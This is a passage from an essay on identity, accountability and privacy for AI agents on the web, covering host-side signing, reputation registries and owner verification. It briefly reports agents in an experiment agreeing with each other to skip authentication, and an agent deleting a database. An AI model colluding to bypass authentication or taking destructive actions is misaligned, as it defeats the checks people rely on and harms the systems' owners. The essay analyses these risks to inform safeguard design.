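The software that hosts a language model, not the model itself, signs requests. This fits Kasselman and colleagues' rule against giving models access to credentials. Leaving identity checks to the models would also be risky, because *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents occasionally agreed with each other to skip authentication.

But whoever controls the host can sign anything. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity with no model involved. For websites that welcome agents but want to keep out scripts that flood them with junk, the paper proposes asking visitors a reading-comprehension question about a long, newly generated report. Eight language models answered 96.5% of these questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the small units of text that models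 process). A correct answer is evidence that some model took part. It doesn't identify the model or show that the same model chose the next action, since a script could send the question to any cheap model and then continue without it.

Even when the intended model is in control, its identity is weak evidence of what it will do. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. The PocketOS agent, for example, could have presented a valid certificate and still deleted the database.

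### New identities are cheap

A record of past behaviour might be a better guide, if agents had to keep the same identity. ERC-8004, a standard launched in January 2026, lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain and leave feedback about other people's agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) examines more than 170,000 registrations made on three blockchains by 13 May.

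| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as part of a Sybil group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

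Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, batch transactions created nearly half of the agents, and one transaction created 182. The figures are evidence against Ramil and colleagues' hope that fees will deter swarms, since these blockchains all charge fees.

Banning an agent achieves little under these conditions, because its operator can register another. Meunier and Major likewise accept that an operator can abandon one web address and start again at a new one. Each ERC-8004 identity is also a transferable token, so a buyer could take over an agent's good reputation without having earned it.

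Some online services limit each person to one account by checking that every account belongs to a different human. *Toward Web 4.0* points out that this check doesn't carry over to agents, whose uniqueness would have to be defined by model, operator and declared capabilities. One operator can run a thousand agents that match on all three. A limit on the operator would work better, such as a quota shared by all of Alice's agents.

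A service could instead require a deposit and keep it if the agent misbehaves. A large deposit would discourage swarms, but it would also exclude honest people with little money. Requiring a named owner is cheaper for honest users and gives the service someone to pursue who, unlike a program, can lose money, a contract or a licence. Ramil and colleagues concede that their framework can show who is responsible but cannot make anyone pay more than the money locked up in advance. Courts have to enforce any further payment, and they need a real person or company behind the owner's DID.

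Microsoft's system starts from that relationship by requiring at least one sponsor for each agent identity. According to *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*, the sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and lifecycle decisions, while a technical owner handles its configuration. A sponsor can be a group, including one whose membership updates automatically (*Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities*, 2026). This keeps an agent from losing its sponsor when one employee leaves, but each member of the group could assume that someone else is watching the agent.

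### Proving there is an owner without naming one

Tying every action to a person would create a detailed record of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and incident reports could identify a user even if the ID contains no name. Websites could track an agent's ID across services, much as they track people with cookies. A provider's database linking IDs to accounts could leak, or a government could demand it. Companies might also rank users by their agents' records and unfairly refuse some users.

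*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents should identify themselves and whoever authorised them, except when viewing content that a person could view anonymously. In that case, the agent could by default show that someone had authorised it without revealing who. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest showing different parties different parts of an ID, with the user's name perhaps available only to government authorities. A shop could then accept an agent because a trusted issuer knows its owner, and learn the owner's name only if a dispute justified it.

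This answers much of the objection, though the issuer still has the list of names. In Ramil and colleagues' system, an agent can choose which facts to disclose, but every disclosure includes its DID, so two services that compare records can tell that they dealt with the same agent. The system's blockchain also permanently records the link between the agent's DID and its owner's. Anyone who connects the owner's DID to Alice can then find every agent she has registered under it.

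Alice could use a different identifier for each service, which would make her harder to track. But an agent banned by one service could then start with a clean record at the next, unless the issuer could link the two identifiers. Chan and colleagues would reserve user identification for high-stakes settings, such as when an AI system interacts with critical infrastructure. An agent reading a public web page can do too little harm to justify recording who sent it.
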